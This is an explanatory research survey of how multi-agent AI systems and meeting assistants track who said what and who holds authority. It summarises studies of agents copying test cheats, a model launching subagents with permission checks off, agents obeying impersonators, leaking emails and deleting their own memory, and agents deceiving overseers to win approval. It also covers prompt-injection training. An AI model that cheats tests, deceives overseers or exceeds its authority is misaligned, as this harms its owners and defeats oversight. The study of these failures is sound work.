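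The record also shows agents how to cheat, so permission explains only part of the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved to a second one.

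Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

The remedy for echoing would do little here, because these agents already know who wrote what. Warnings did more. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

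What passes to the next agent also matters. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, with no teammates' code to look at, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the hedge fund, by contrast, the successors received the full record, and several continued the drift it contained. The two tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but if Dana has to replace her coding agent halfway through the job, a short handover note may be safer than the whole transcript.

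## Whose instructions count when many agents and people share a channel

A short handover note can stop one agent's bad habits from passing to the next, but it may also leave out who asked for what. This matters more when several people are involved. Suppose Dana moves the job to a shared channel where she, her colleague Sam, the coding agent, the reviewing agent and an automatic monitor all post. Sam may report faults, but only Dana may approve a release. To follow that rule, the coding agent has to know who wrote each message and how much authority the writer has, and it can get either one wrong independently of the other.

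### More speakers than roles

The chat template has no separate role for a second person or agent, so a harness often puts messages from other people, other agents and background tasks in the user slot, with only a name at the start of each message to tell them apart. Anyone in the channel could type such a name, unlike a role tag, but Ye and colleagues' probe experiments showed that the name can still influence the model.

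OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a model to chat channels, email, tools and a lasting memory. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used it to run six agents in a two-week live test, reported in *Agents of Chaos*. On every turn, OpenClaw gives the model files containing its operating instructions, its persona and a profile of its owner, and the agent can edit all of them. By default, a timer also starts a turn every 30 minutes with a prompt to work through a checklist. The owner, other people and other agents write to the agent by email and on Discord, a chat service. The model therefore has to work out whether a piece of text came from its owner, another person or agent, the timer or its own past edits.

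### An instruction passed from agent to agent

Suppose Dana posts, "Once the review has passed, put the fix live after six, and leave the price list alone." The coding agent, now the lead agent, hands the release to a subagent, another model it starts to do one part of the job.

| Step | What the next reader receives | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dana posts her message | Her words in the lead agent's user slot, after the name "Dana" | Which account sent it, if the harness passes on only the name |
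| The lead agent writes a brief | "Deploy the checkout fix. Dana has approved it." | Her conditions, and the line between her words and the lead agent's |
| The harness starts the subagent | The brief, as the first message in its user slot | The fact that an agent wrote the brief |
| The subagent reports back | "Deployed as the user requested", as a tool result | Which user, and which request |

From the third step on, the subagent can't recover what Dana said. The user tag on its brief is correct in a sense, because the lead agent is the subagent's user, but the subagent may mistake the whole brief for Dana's own words. Fable 5.1 tried to exploit this ambiguity when it opened a subagent's session with an order written in a user's name.

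Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more prone to distorting the user's intent when it communicates with subagents, but gives no figure. It adds that the model's behaviour may not have changed, because Anthropic had altered its internal safeguards and its instructions for subagents, and either change could have affected how often the distortion occurred.

An agent can also pass on more authority than it was given, even when no one misquotes the user. In less than 0.001% of monitored completions, Fable 5.1 wrote scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, although it was working under auto mode's checks. In one case, it did this while trying to debug some new tools at the user's request, and auto mode blocked the command.

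In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found similar losses when instructions passed between agents working for different people or organisations. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which current models worked through Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. When agents delegated a task, they often dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Some final records had no link to the instruction that authorised them, and some agents acted on expired approvals. In one contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record where one should have been.

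A message can also carry too little authority. In one software release, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The format gave a block no more force than any other message, and nothing in the study suggests that the release agent was confused about who had sent the warning.

### What sender labels record

Message formats differ in how precisely they identify senders and recipients. The table compares the format in OpenAI's Model Spec with those of the two systems these researchers used.

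| Format | Sender | Recipient | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages | A role, such as user or tool | An optional field, such as the name of a tool | Which person or agent wrote the message, if several share a role |
| OpenClaw with Discord | A display name that can change, and an account ID that can't | A channel or an email address | Whether the sender is the owner, unless the agent knows the owner's ID |
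| The message hub in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study | One of the agents in a directory | One agent or all of them | Whose instruction lies behind the message |

The hub can deliver either plain text or a structured message. Replacing the standard protocol for messages between agents with a direct relay did not systematically change the results, which varied more with message length and the number of agents. Reliable delivery therefore isn't enough, and Shekkizhar and colleagues call for structured fields showing where a message's content came from, what the sender can do and who may see the content.

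A recipient label is also useful only if the agent understands who will read the message. Ash, one of Shapira and colleagues' agents, wrote in a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only". The post revealed that somebody had given Ash a secret, though not what the secret was.

### Obeying people who are not the owner

Each agent in Shapira and colleagues' test had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and most of them did not own the agents they talked to. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the study shows what can happen but not how often.

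Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for people who had no connection with their owner. They complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even those that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine that concerned other people.

These agents could tell, at least sometimes, that they were not talking to their owner, so their errors in the two cases below were mainly about authority. When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number contained in an email when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Jarvis seems to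 have judged how sensitive the request sounded, without working out whether this person was entitled to the email.

In another case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner by taking the owner's display name on Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's account ID hadn't changed and refused the requests. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and tone. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, took a new name and gave the researcher administrative access.

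The same model with the same owner passed the test in one channel and failed it in another. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in any channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services would need a reliable ID on each.

An agent can lose track of who wrote the text it relies on. One researcher persuaded Ash to keep the rules for its Discord channel in an outside document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added harmful rules, and Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. Ash may have remembered who had proposed the document, but it treated every later edit as part of its own rules.

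In another case, an agent read its own earlier posts in a shared channel, mistook them for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. If the harness returned those posts as channel messages rather than under the assistant's tag, the model had little more than a name to identify them as its own.

The agents also resisted some attacks. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both disbelieved the email, but confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. The two agents also took each other's agreement as extra evidence, though both had relied on the same account.

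Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Ash, for example, spent over an hour promising an angry researcher that it would leave the server while its owner was absent, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it to.

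They also argue that a model can't reliably authenticate instructions because it receives both instructions and data as tokens. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the model alone, but the program around the model can still check which account sent a message. Immature software may also have caused some of the failures, since scheduled tasks often didn't run and the agents needed a lot of help with their setup. Fixing those problems would not help Doug recognize that a stranger shouldn't have a list of its owner's files.

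### A test of identity that the model invents

Without an account ID, a model may try to establish who someone is by asking questions. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this with five chat models. They told each model they had helped develop it, and all five replied that they couldn't verify this. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, answered with technical explanations that drew on public information about the model family, and asked for a verdict.

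| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused, because it couldn't check the answers | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Asked questions, but said they tested knowledge and not identity | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and marked a test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and marked a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and marked a test | Accepted as a developer |

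The three models that accepted the claim had set the questions, decided what a good answer would contain and marked the answers themselves. Some of their questions concerned private details, such as undisclosed datasets, and they had no record to check the answers against. Qwen nevertheless welcomed its supposed developer back and offered to help with the code. Harder questions wouldn't solve the problem, because a correct answer shows only that somebody knows the answer.

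The models accepted the identity but did not grant more authority because of it. Qwen and Mistral said that a verified developer got no extra access and no relaxed safety rules. Llama claimed to see hidden settings of the system it was running on, some of which didn't match the actual computer, but it refused to reveal server names or passwords. These models mistook who was speaking but were mostly right about what that person was allowed to have, which is the reverse of Doug's error with the files.

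That separation is less secure than it sounds. Abbas and Xu asked the models about permissions but gave them no tools to misuse. If an agent saved "developer, verified" in its memory, a later session could treat the note as fact, with no sign that only the model had verified it. The study tested each model with one procedure, so it doesn't show how often any of them would make the mistake. Llama 3.2 is old, but the Qwen and Mistral models are recent enough that age is a poor explanation.

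### Knowing the speaker and believing too much

An agent can also identify the speaker and understand their role, yet still approve something it should reject. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of review in which one agent asked another, the overseer, for approval. The overseer had to check a data-processing proposal against privacy rules, a piece of code for security faults, or a research report against the plan its researchers had registered in advance. Every request contained something that justified rejection, and the overseer had tools for reading the relevant documents.

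The researchers told the requesting agent to win approval by persuasion, by deception or by coercion. Deception meant making false claims, either about the facts or about what the agent itself could do or had access to. They estimated the effect for each pair of models and each kind of review with the equation

y = β₀ + τT + α + ε

where y is 1 if the overseer approved and 0 if it didn't, and T is 1 if the requesting agent had orders to influence the overseer. The term β₀ is the starting level, α allows for differences between scenarios, and ε covers everything else. The effect of the influence is τ, the change in the approval rate. These are the averages across the three kinds of review, in percentage points:

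| Method | Rise in approval when the agent used the method as instructed | Rise across all runs with that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The comparison with ordinary runs is slightly unfair. Those runs ended with the overseer's first decision, while agents told to influence the overseer could keep trying after a rejection, so some of the rise may come from asking more than once. All three methods allowed repeated attempts, so this can't easily explain why deception beat persuasion by 12 to 18 points.

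Nothing in these conversations disguised the sender. An overseer with a perfect record of who said what would have known that the requesting agent made the claim, but not that the claim was false. It needed a way to check the claim, or a rule against relying on claims from an agent with an interest in the outcome. If Dana's coding agent tells the reviewer that all the tests passed, the reviewer should look at the test results.

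Agents rarely check one another's factual claims unprompted. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source, although some repeated a calculation. One lead agent accepted quotations that another agent attributed to four news outlets, and filed its report without opening any of the sources. Fact-checking happened only when the system enforced it, for instance by automatically comparing two results.

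False claims also work between agents of equal standing. When two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, deception raised the deceiving agent's average result by 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion helped little overall, because more negotiations ended without an agreement. Smith and colleagues instructed the agents to deceive, so the results measure what agents can do to each other but are weak evidence of how often they would deceive without being told to.

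### How many failures come from roles or communication

Published taxonomies of multi-agent failures count communication errors in general, but none gives a separate share for mistakes about who said what. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in seven multi-agent frameworks running on models from 2024 and 2025. In their classification, MAST, about 44% of failures come from system design, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor verification. Agents disobeying their assigned role account for only 1.5%.

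The 32% covers much more than speaker attribution. *ToMAS* (2026) describes this category as failures to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. It would include an agent that knows what another agent said but ignores it. *ToMAS* adds that such failures persist even when developers spell out each agent's role.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer taxonomy and analyses 3,211 debates in which a group of agents reached a wrong answer. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and agreement or decision-making was faulty in 83.4%. One debate can have several labels, so these percentages can't be added up or compared directly with MAST's lower shares.

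The labels also don't show what caused a failure, since 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer contained at least one error. Coordination problems distinguish failed debates from successful ones better, appearing in 53% of failures and 14% of successes. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed, but giving them access to evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

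These debates could hardly reveal the errors seen in Shapira and colleagues' test, because the agents were answering questions together and no agent's approval released money, files or software. Pitre and colleagues also built their taxonomy from debates that ended in a wrong answer, whereas a release without Dana's permission might work perfectly and count as a success. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw something similar in a dispute over a service contract. Both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but one had disclosed information its own side had told it to keep confidential.

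Shekkizhar and colleagues' taxonomy includes agents with different principals, and it has separate categories for altered limits and lost records of authorisation. They don't report how often each type occurs, because they ran each harness only with models that work well with it and could not fully separate the harness's effects from the model's. It is therefore still unknown what share of failures in shared channels comes from mistaking the speaker, or from giving a correctly identified speaker too much authority.

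## Keeping track of speakers in group chats and meetings

Suppose Dana holds a call with three colleagues while an assistant takes notes. Dana proposes switching the shop to a new payment provider on Friday. Sam objects, "Not until someone has tested refunds." Ines replies, "I can do that by Thursday," and Tom says that's fine with him. A week later, Ines asks the assistant, "What did I promise to do?"

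To answer, the assistant needs a record that still connects Ines to her sentence and the sentence to Sam's objection. That connection can break at any of five steps:

| Step | Possible error | What the record then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the voices | Sam and Ines count as one person | Sam objected and then offered to run the tests |
| Labelling the transcript | Ines's voice gets Tom's name | Tom promised to test refunds |
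| Linking the reply | "That" points to Dana's proposal | Ines promised to switch providers by Thursday |
| Storing the statement | Only "Refund tests due Thursday" remains | A deadline that belongs to nobody |
| Answering the question | The assistant doesn't know that Ines is asking | A correct record, but possibly an answer about Dana |

In a typed chat, each message normally arrives with a name, so errors tend to start at the third step. In a spoken meeting, the assistant also has to work out each speaker's name.

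### Separating the voices

Diarisation splits a recording into stretches of speech and assigns each to a speaker. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for the second step. The program turns each stretch of speech into a voiceprint, a list of numbers e that describes how the voice sounds, and compares it with the stored voiceprint v of each speaker identified so far. The similarity e · v is 1 when the two are identical. If the highest similarity is at least 0.35, the program assigns the speech to that speaker. Otherwise it adds a new speaker, so nobody has to specify the number of speakers in advance.

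When a match reaches 0.40, the program also updates the stored voiceprint:

v ← (0.95v + 0.05e) / |0.95v + 0.05e|

This lets the voiceprint adapt as a person's voice changes during the conversation, while the higher threshold keeps doubtful matches from corrupting it. After each session, the program merges speaker labels that probably belong to the same person.

The updates and merging raised accuracy from 57.4% to 95.0% on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues, and from 70.3% to 87.9% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. On the team's own synthetic speech, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.7%. Jia and colleagues made the task easier by telling the program where each utterance began and ended, and by using only AMI utterances that did not overlap. Even so, the program attributed about one in eight meeting utterances to the wrong person. If such errors were independent, the chance of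 attributing Dana's proposal, Sam's objection and Ines's promise all correctly would be 0.879³, or 68%.

In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested complete systems that had to find the boundaries too. They measured word errors after matching each speaker in the transcript to the real speaker who fit best. With the speech recogniser Whisper and the diarisation program DiariZen, the error rate was 16% for conversations between two people, 38% for AMI meetings and 60% for noisy dinner parties. These rates include both misheard words and words given to the wrong person. For the dinner parties, the rate was about as high when they ignored who was speaking, so most of the errors there probably came from mishearing the words.

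### Matching words to a voice

A model that can tell voices apart may still guess the speaker from what was said. For example, if Sam usually does the testing, the model may attribute "I can do that by Thursday" to Sam. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) designed a test to expose this kind of guessing. They gave 20 speech models 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 recordings of meetings, conversations and broadcasts, which averaged four speakers each. Some questions asked how many people were speaking or which of five voices had said a sentence. Others required some reasoning, such as finding another sentence by the person who said "apple".

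For each reasoning question, Lee and colleagues made a second version of the recording that used a clone of another participant's voice for one decisive sentence. The words stayed the same, but the correct answer changed. A model that relies only on the words will answer both versions the same way, so it can't get both right. Eight reviewers checked that each question had exactly one correct answer, which they could find from the recording.

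| Model | Matching a sentence to a voice | Finding another sentence by the same person | Same, with both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o, audio version | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B Instruct | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| The same Qwen model after training on swapped voices | 80.1% | 91.6% | 70.8% |
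| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Across all tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.8%, or 75.8% when both versions of each reasoning question had to be answered correctly. Most of the open models were close to chance at telling voices apart and matching sentences to them, which points to a problem with audio perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently distinguish voices, so its drop from 96.2% to 47.6% suggests that it relies on the words when they offer a plausible answer.

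The clones might also not have sounded enough like the people they imitated. But reviewers listened to every pair and rejected poor ones, and the trained Qwen model got most of the same pairs right, so the voices contained enough information. That model may have had an advantage, though, because it had trained on cloned voices, even if they came from a different speech generator.

The training had the model write a transcript with speaker labels before answering, and rewarded it for both the transcript and the answer. Without the swapped voices in the training data, the model's score on the reasoning pairs fell from 60.0% to 43.0%. Training also helped with a spoken form of Ines's question, in which two people state their preferences and one then asks something like "What is my favourite city?" The original model chose the right person's answer 61.3% of the time and the trained model 97.7%,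 compared with 50% for guessing between the two.

### Whether the fault is in hearing or reasoning

Giving a model a perfect transcript removes the need to interpret audio. Kwon and colleagues did this with some of the 12,873 items in their benchmark, which uses conversations about 1 to 3.5 minutes long. In 4,926 items, the model answers a question about the conversation with a short phrase. In the other 7,947, it classifies whether the same person did or said two given things.

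Given a correct transcript with speaker labels, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.8% of the short questions but only 57.9% of the same-person questions, where guessing gives 50%. The best result on the same-person questions was 65.4%, from the larger Mistral 24B using an automatic transcript. Models that processed the audio directly scored 50% to 58%. Kwon and colleagues note that a model can often answer the short questions from context without identifying the speaker, which helps explain the gap.

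They conclude that current systems cannot match statements to speakers, but their results support only the narrower claim that small models from 2025 or earlier reasoned poorly about speakers, even when given correct transcripts. They did not test Mistral 24B on those transcripts, and it might have done considerably better. They also give no human score, which would have shown whether some of the questions, written by GPT-4o and checked by people, were unclear. More than half the items come from conversations between two people.

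Results differ with a stronger model. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the voice agent the fourth participant in a conversation with three simulated people. In some tasks, the three argue about a factual question and then ask the agent who claimed what. In others, all four play a game in two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader says a word, the other team's follower must respond. The agent is a follower, so it has to recognise the opposing leader's voice and respond only to that leader.

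| Model and input | Questions about the discussion | Questions whose answer is a speaker's name | Speaking or staying silent correctly in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcript with speaker labels | 87.5% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcript without labels | 4.8% | 27.3% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 73.3% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Covo-Audio, the best real-time agent on the questions | 32.6% | 37.4% | 48.8% |
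| GPT-Realtime | 14.0% | 16.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 4.9% | 5.8% | 52.6% |
| Guessing | no fixed rate | 33.3% | 50% |

The labels were anonymous, such as "Speaker 1", so the model still had to work out the names. The score without labels was near zero partly because Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a text model could answer with speaker information and not without it. In the more informative comparison, between labelled text and audio, the same model lost 14 points on the discussion questions and fell to chance in the game when it had to identify the speakers from the audio. Shih and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem is recognising who spoke, not reasoning about it.

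The rules of the game were not too hard. When only one person played against the agent, GPT-Realtime spoke or stayed silent correctly 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Live 68%. In the full game, agents' timing stayed near chance even when they were told that several people might be present. It's less clear why Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually name a speaker in the discussions but not follow the game. The players' turns are often a single word, such as "Penguin", which gives the model very little speech from which to recognize a voice.

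The recordings were easier than a real meeting because the synthetic voices were clearly different and never overlapped. Overlapping speech makes up 24.5% of the AMI meeting corpus.

A model could reply sensibly without following who said what. Given a transcript with no speaker labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 4.8% of the questions correctly, but it replied appropriately 75% of the time when the three people asked the agent to settle their argument. GPT-5 judged whether the replies were consistent with the debate, and human reviewers broadly agreed with its verdicts. So in Dana's meeting, an assistant could comment reasonably on the refund tests without knowing who had promised to run them.

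### Linking a reply to the decision it changes

An assistant that knows Ines said "I can do that" also needs to know that she was responding to Sam. *DecisionTraceBench* (Du, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could reconstruct a whole decision in Chinese conversations about finance. In one worked example, a speaker starts checking some equipment at a value of 3 million yuan. A second speaker stops the check because an invoice is missing, resumes it at 2.9 million when the papers are in order, and settles on that figure.

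A system has to recover every required step, with its value, its speaker, its place in the sequence and the time at which it occurred. It also has to identify the scope of each statement, for instance whether the speaker was presenting an application, reviewing technical details or giving formal approval. One error in any of these fails the whole chain. For each recording, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (G + P − L)

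where TP is the number of chains the system got completely right, G is the number in the answer key, P is the number it produced, and L is the number of extra chains that the recording supports but the key does not contain.

The main test used 25 recordings of people performing scripts, with two to four speakers and a total of 293 chains. The highest-scoring system combined an automatic transcript with the language model Astra. It scored 21.4% and got 82 chains completely right. Gemini 4 Argon, working directly from the audio, scored 18.8%, but with so few recordings this difference is too small to show which system is better. The other five systems scored between 5.7% and 11.1%. Guessing would score close to zero because the systems had to write the chains themselves.

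Mishearing the audio accounts for only part of this. When Du and colleagues gave Astra the written scripts with speaker labels and dropped the timing requirement, its score rose to 38.7%, compared with 29.0% without the labels. Most failures with the labelled scripts involved misreading the decision, and the most common errors were about the content or scope of a step. Speaker errors appeared in 21.7% of the failed chains with labels and 34.6% without them. Even with correct labels, a model can still credit the wrong person with a decision if it misidentifies the sentence that settled it.

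The strict scoring makes the systems look worse than an ordinary user might find them. Working from transcripts of the human recordings, Astra got 42.8% of the one-step chains right but only 13.6% of those with three or more steps. Another system reached 74.6% on synthetic conversations of 1.5 to 4.5 minutes when timing didn't count. The human recordings lasted 8 to 54 minutes, so length is probably one reason for the difference, though the scripts also differed.

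The score also detects errors that a check of the final result would miss. Astra found the correct final value for 166 of the 266 decisions that had one, but gave an incomplete or incorrect history for 85 of those 166. Similarly, minutes of Dana's meeting could correctly record that the switch will happen on Friday but omit that Sam had blocked it until someone tested refunds.

### Storing the statement

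An assistant that serves a group for months can't reread the whole conversation each time someone asks a question. Many systems therefore extract facts from the conversation, store them, and retrieve the few that seem relevant. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on typed chats in which every message had a named author, so no system had to recognise a voice.

They generated 30,000 messages for each of four fields, including healthcare and finance, with 6 to 18 people in each field. For every message, a program chose the author, the audience and the message being replied to, and GPT-5 then wrote the text to fit the author's role and tone. Some messages contained mistakes, about a quarter of the replies disagreed with an earlier point, and the group occasionally reversed a decision.

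Each question comes from a particular person, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. A model drafted each question from a message in the chat, and an agent with a search tool tried to answer it. If the agent succeeded, the question became harder and the agent tried again. Yang and colleagues kept only the questions the agent got wrong.

The table below illustrates their six categories with questions from Dana's group. BM25, a long-established form of keyword search, runs here on the original messages. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts facts.

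| Category | Example | Best score | BM25 | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several messages | Whose work must be finished before Dana can switch providers? | 42.3% | 40.1% | 22.0% |
| Updated knowledge | Is Friday still the date? | 27.1% | 25.2% | 4.7% |
| Ambiguous terms | Tom asks about the "launch", which Sam always calls the "cutover" | 37.7% | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Questions about the asker | What did I promise to do? | 46.9% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
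| Time | What was due the day before the switch? | 54.9% | 54.9% | 16.7% |
| Unanswerable questions | What did Tom say about tax? (He said nothing) | 82.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Average for one system | | 46.0% | 43.2% | 25.7% |

Hindsight had the best average score and was the only one of five memory systems to beat keyword search. Mem0's high score on unanswerable questions is weak evidence of good memory, because a system that stores little will often find nothing and report that the answer is missing.

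Yang and colleagues trace the poor results to two assumptions that suit a chat with one user. The first is that every fact is about "the user", so a system needs names only to keep people's memories separate, not as part of the facts themselves. In Dana's call, this assumption can turn Ines's promise into "Refund tests will be done by Thursday". The second is that a new statement replaces an old one that contradicts it. If Dana wants Friday and Sam wants Monday, a system that keeps only the later statement loses one person's view, while a system that keeps both without names has no way to choose between the dates. Yang and colleagues blame Mem0's 4.7% on the latter problem.

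Most errors occurred because the answering model never received the message it needed. Depending on the system, this happened for 41% to 79% of the questions. For another 7% to 24%, the model received the right message but still answered wrongly. Ambiguous terms were an exception, since the model usually failed on them even with the right message.

These results show that extraction loses something important, but they don't show that the speaker's name is the main loss, because extraction also discards the order of replies and the exact wording, which keyword search preserves. The memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, for extraction, while the much stronger GPT-5 wrote the answers, so newer extraction models might lose less. All the scores are low partly because the questions were chosen from those a search agent had failed to answer. That selection should have hurt keyword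 search at least as much as the memory systems, so its strong results are harder to dismiss.

Jia and colleagues isolated the effect of speaker information more directly. Their memory system stores each message with links to its speaker and the people addressed, along with facts labelled by name and a profile of each participant. They tested it on synthetic conversations in which the same people met 8 to 12 times. On questions about who said something and to whom, it scored 87.5 out of 100. The best of ten other systems scored 61.3, and most of the others scored 32 to 45. Those systems received the correct speaker labels, while theirs had to recognise the voices itself.

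Removing the links while keeping the speakers' names lowered the overall score from 84.0 to 78.6. In Dana's meeting, the name alone would show that Ines offered to do "that", and the link would show she was answering Sam. The team designed both the memory and the benchmark, and trained the retrieval step partly on questions from the benchmark. The training explains little of the advantage, because an untrained version still scored 86.0 on the attribution questions.

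### Meeting notes and medical scribes

None of these six studies measured how often automatic meeting notes or AI medical scribes credit a statement to the wrong person. Their scores can't be used to estimate that rate, because a summary leaves out most of what people said and would therefore omit many attribution errors. A single error that did reach the summary could still be serious. If a patient's daughter mentions that she has stopped taking her own tablets, and the scribe records that the patient has stopped, the doctor may change the patient's treatment by mistake. To measure the rate, researchers would have to compare finished notes with recordings, statement by statement.

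### How this differs from an agent's mistakes about authority

Models in HEAR often kept following the words when the evidence about who had produced them changed, as in Ye and colleagues' tests with role tags. Fact extraction, like the brief a lead agent writes for a subagent, can also keep a decision but omit who made it.

An agent whose user slot holds messages from several senders may have less information about who sent each one than the systems in GroupMemBench, which received a reliable author's name with every message. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because nobody in these tests acts on the answer. Ines can correct an assistant that says Tom promised to test refunds, but a coding agent that mistakes Tom's "fine" for Dana's approval of the switch may move the shop to the new provider before anyone notices. Only DecisionTraceBench makes authority part of the task, and errors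 of scope were among the most common there.

These tests also don't include anyone pretending to be someone else to get something done. In HEAR, the correct answer is always the person whose voice the listener hears, even when a computer produced it. An agent that always answered this way would accept a clone of Dana's voice as Dana, so an agent that can release software needs better proof of identity than a familiar voice.

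## Ways to keep a record of who said what

Developers can try to reduce speaker attribution errors by training the model to respect the ranking of roles, changing its input so that every token carries a role, or keeping the record in the surrounding software, where the model can't write to it. Reminders in the text are easier to add, but the model can misread them like any other text. Some have helped, such as the declared roles that reduced echoing between agents, while others, such as Claude Code's notice that no human has replied, have no published results.

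### Training models to follow the ranking

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on fixed examples in 2024. A successor from OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a program scores them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the system, developer, user and tool roles in that order. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that role i's instructions allow, then

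Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

If the developer asks for valid JSON and the user asks for Spanish, the model should write JSON in Spanish. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the model should ignore that request. Taken literally, the rule of following any instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one would also have the model obey instructions on a web page, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority.

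Each training task pairs a simple rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, with a short program that checks whether the reply kept to it. A second model writes the conflicting message from the lower role and revises it after testing it on the model in training, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. These are the results for GPT-5-Mini:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
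| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Injections resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score comes from a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers, who could revise theirs, succeeded on about one task in nine. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. Having a second copy of the model check each reply cut the human attackers' success rate further, to 7.1%.

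A model can also pass many of these tests by refusing too much. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the system message marks as not confidential. Without those tasks, the model's average helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

Other successors change what the model practises on:

- *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about how the system's and user's instructions relate before it answers. Guo and colleagues object that its attacks are fixed and that its tasks are often hard for reasons unrelated to the ranking.
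- *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each, which produces a reliable right answer and a reliable wrong one.
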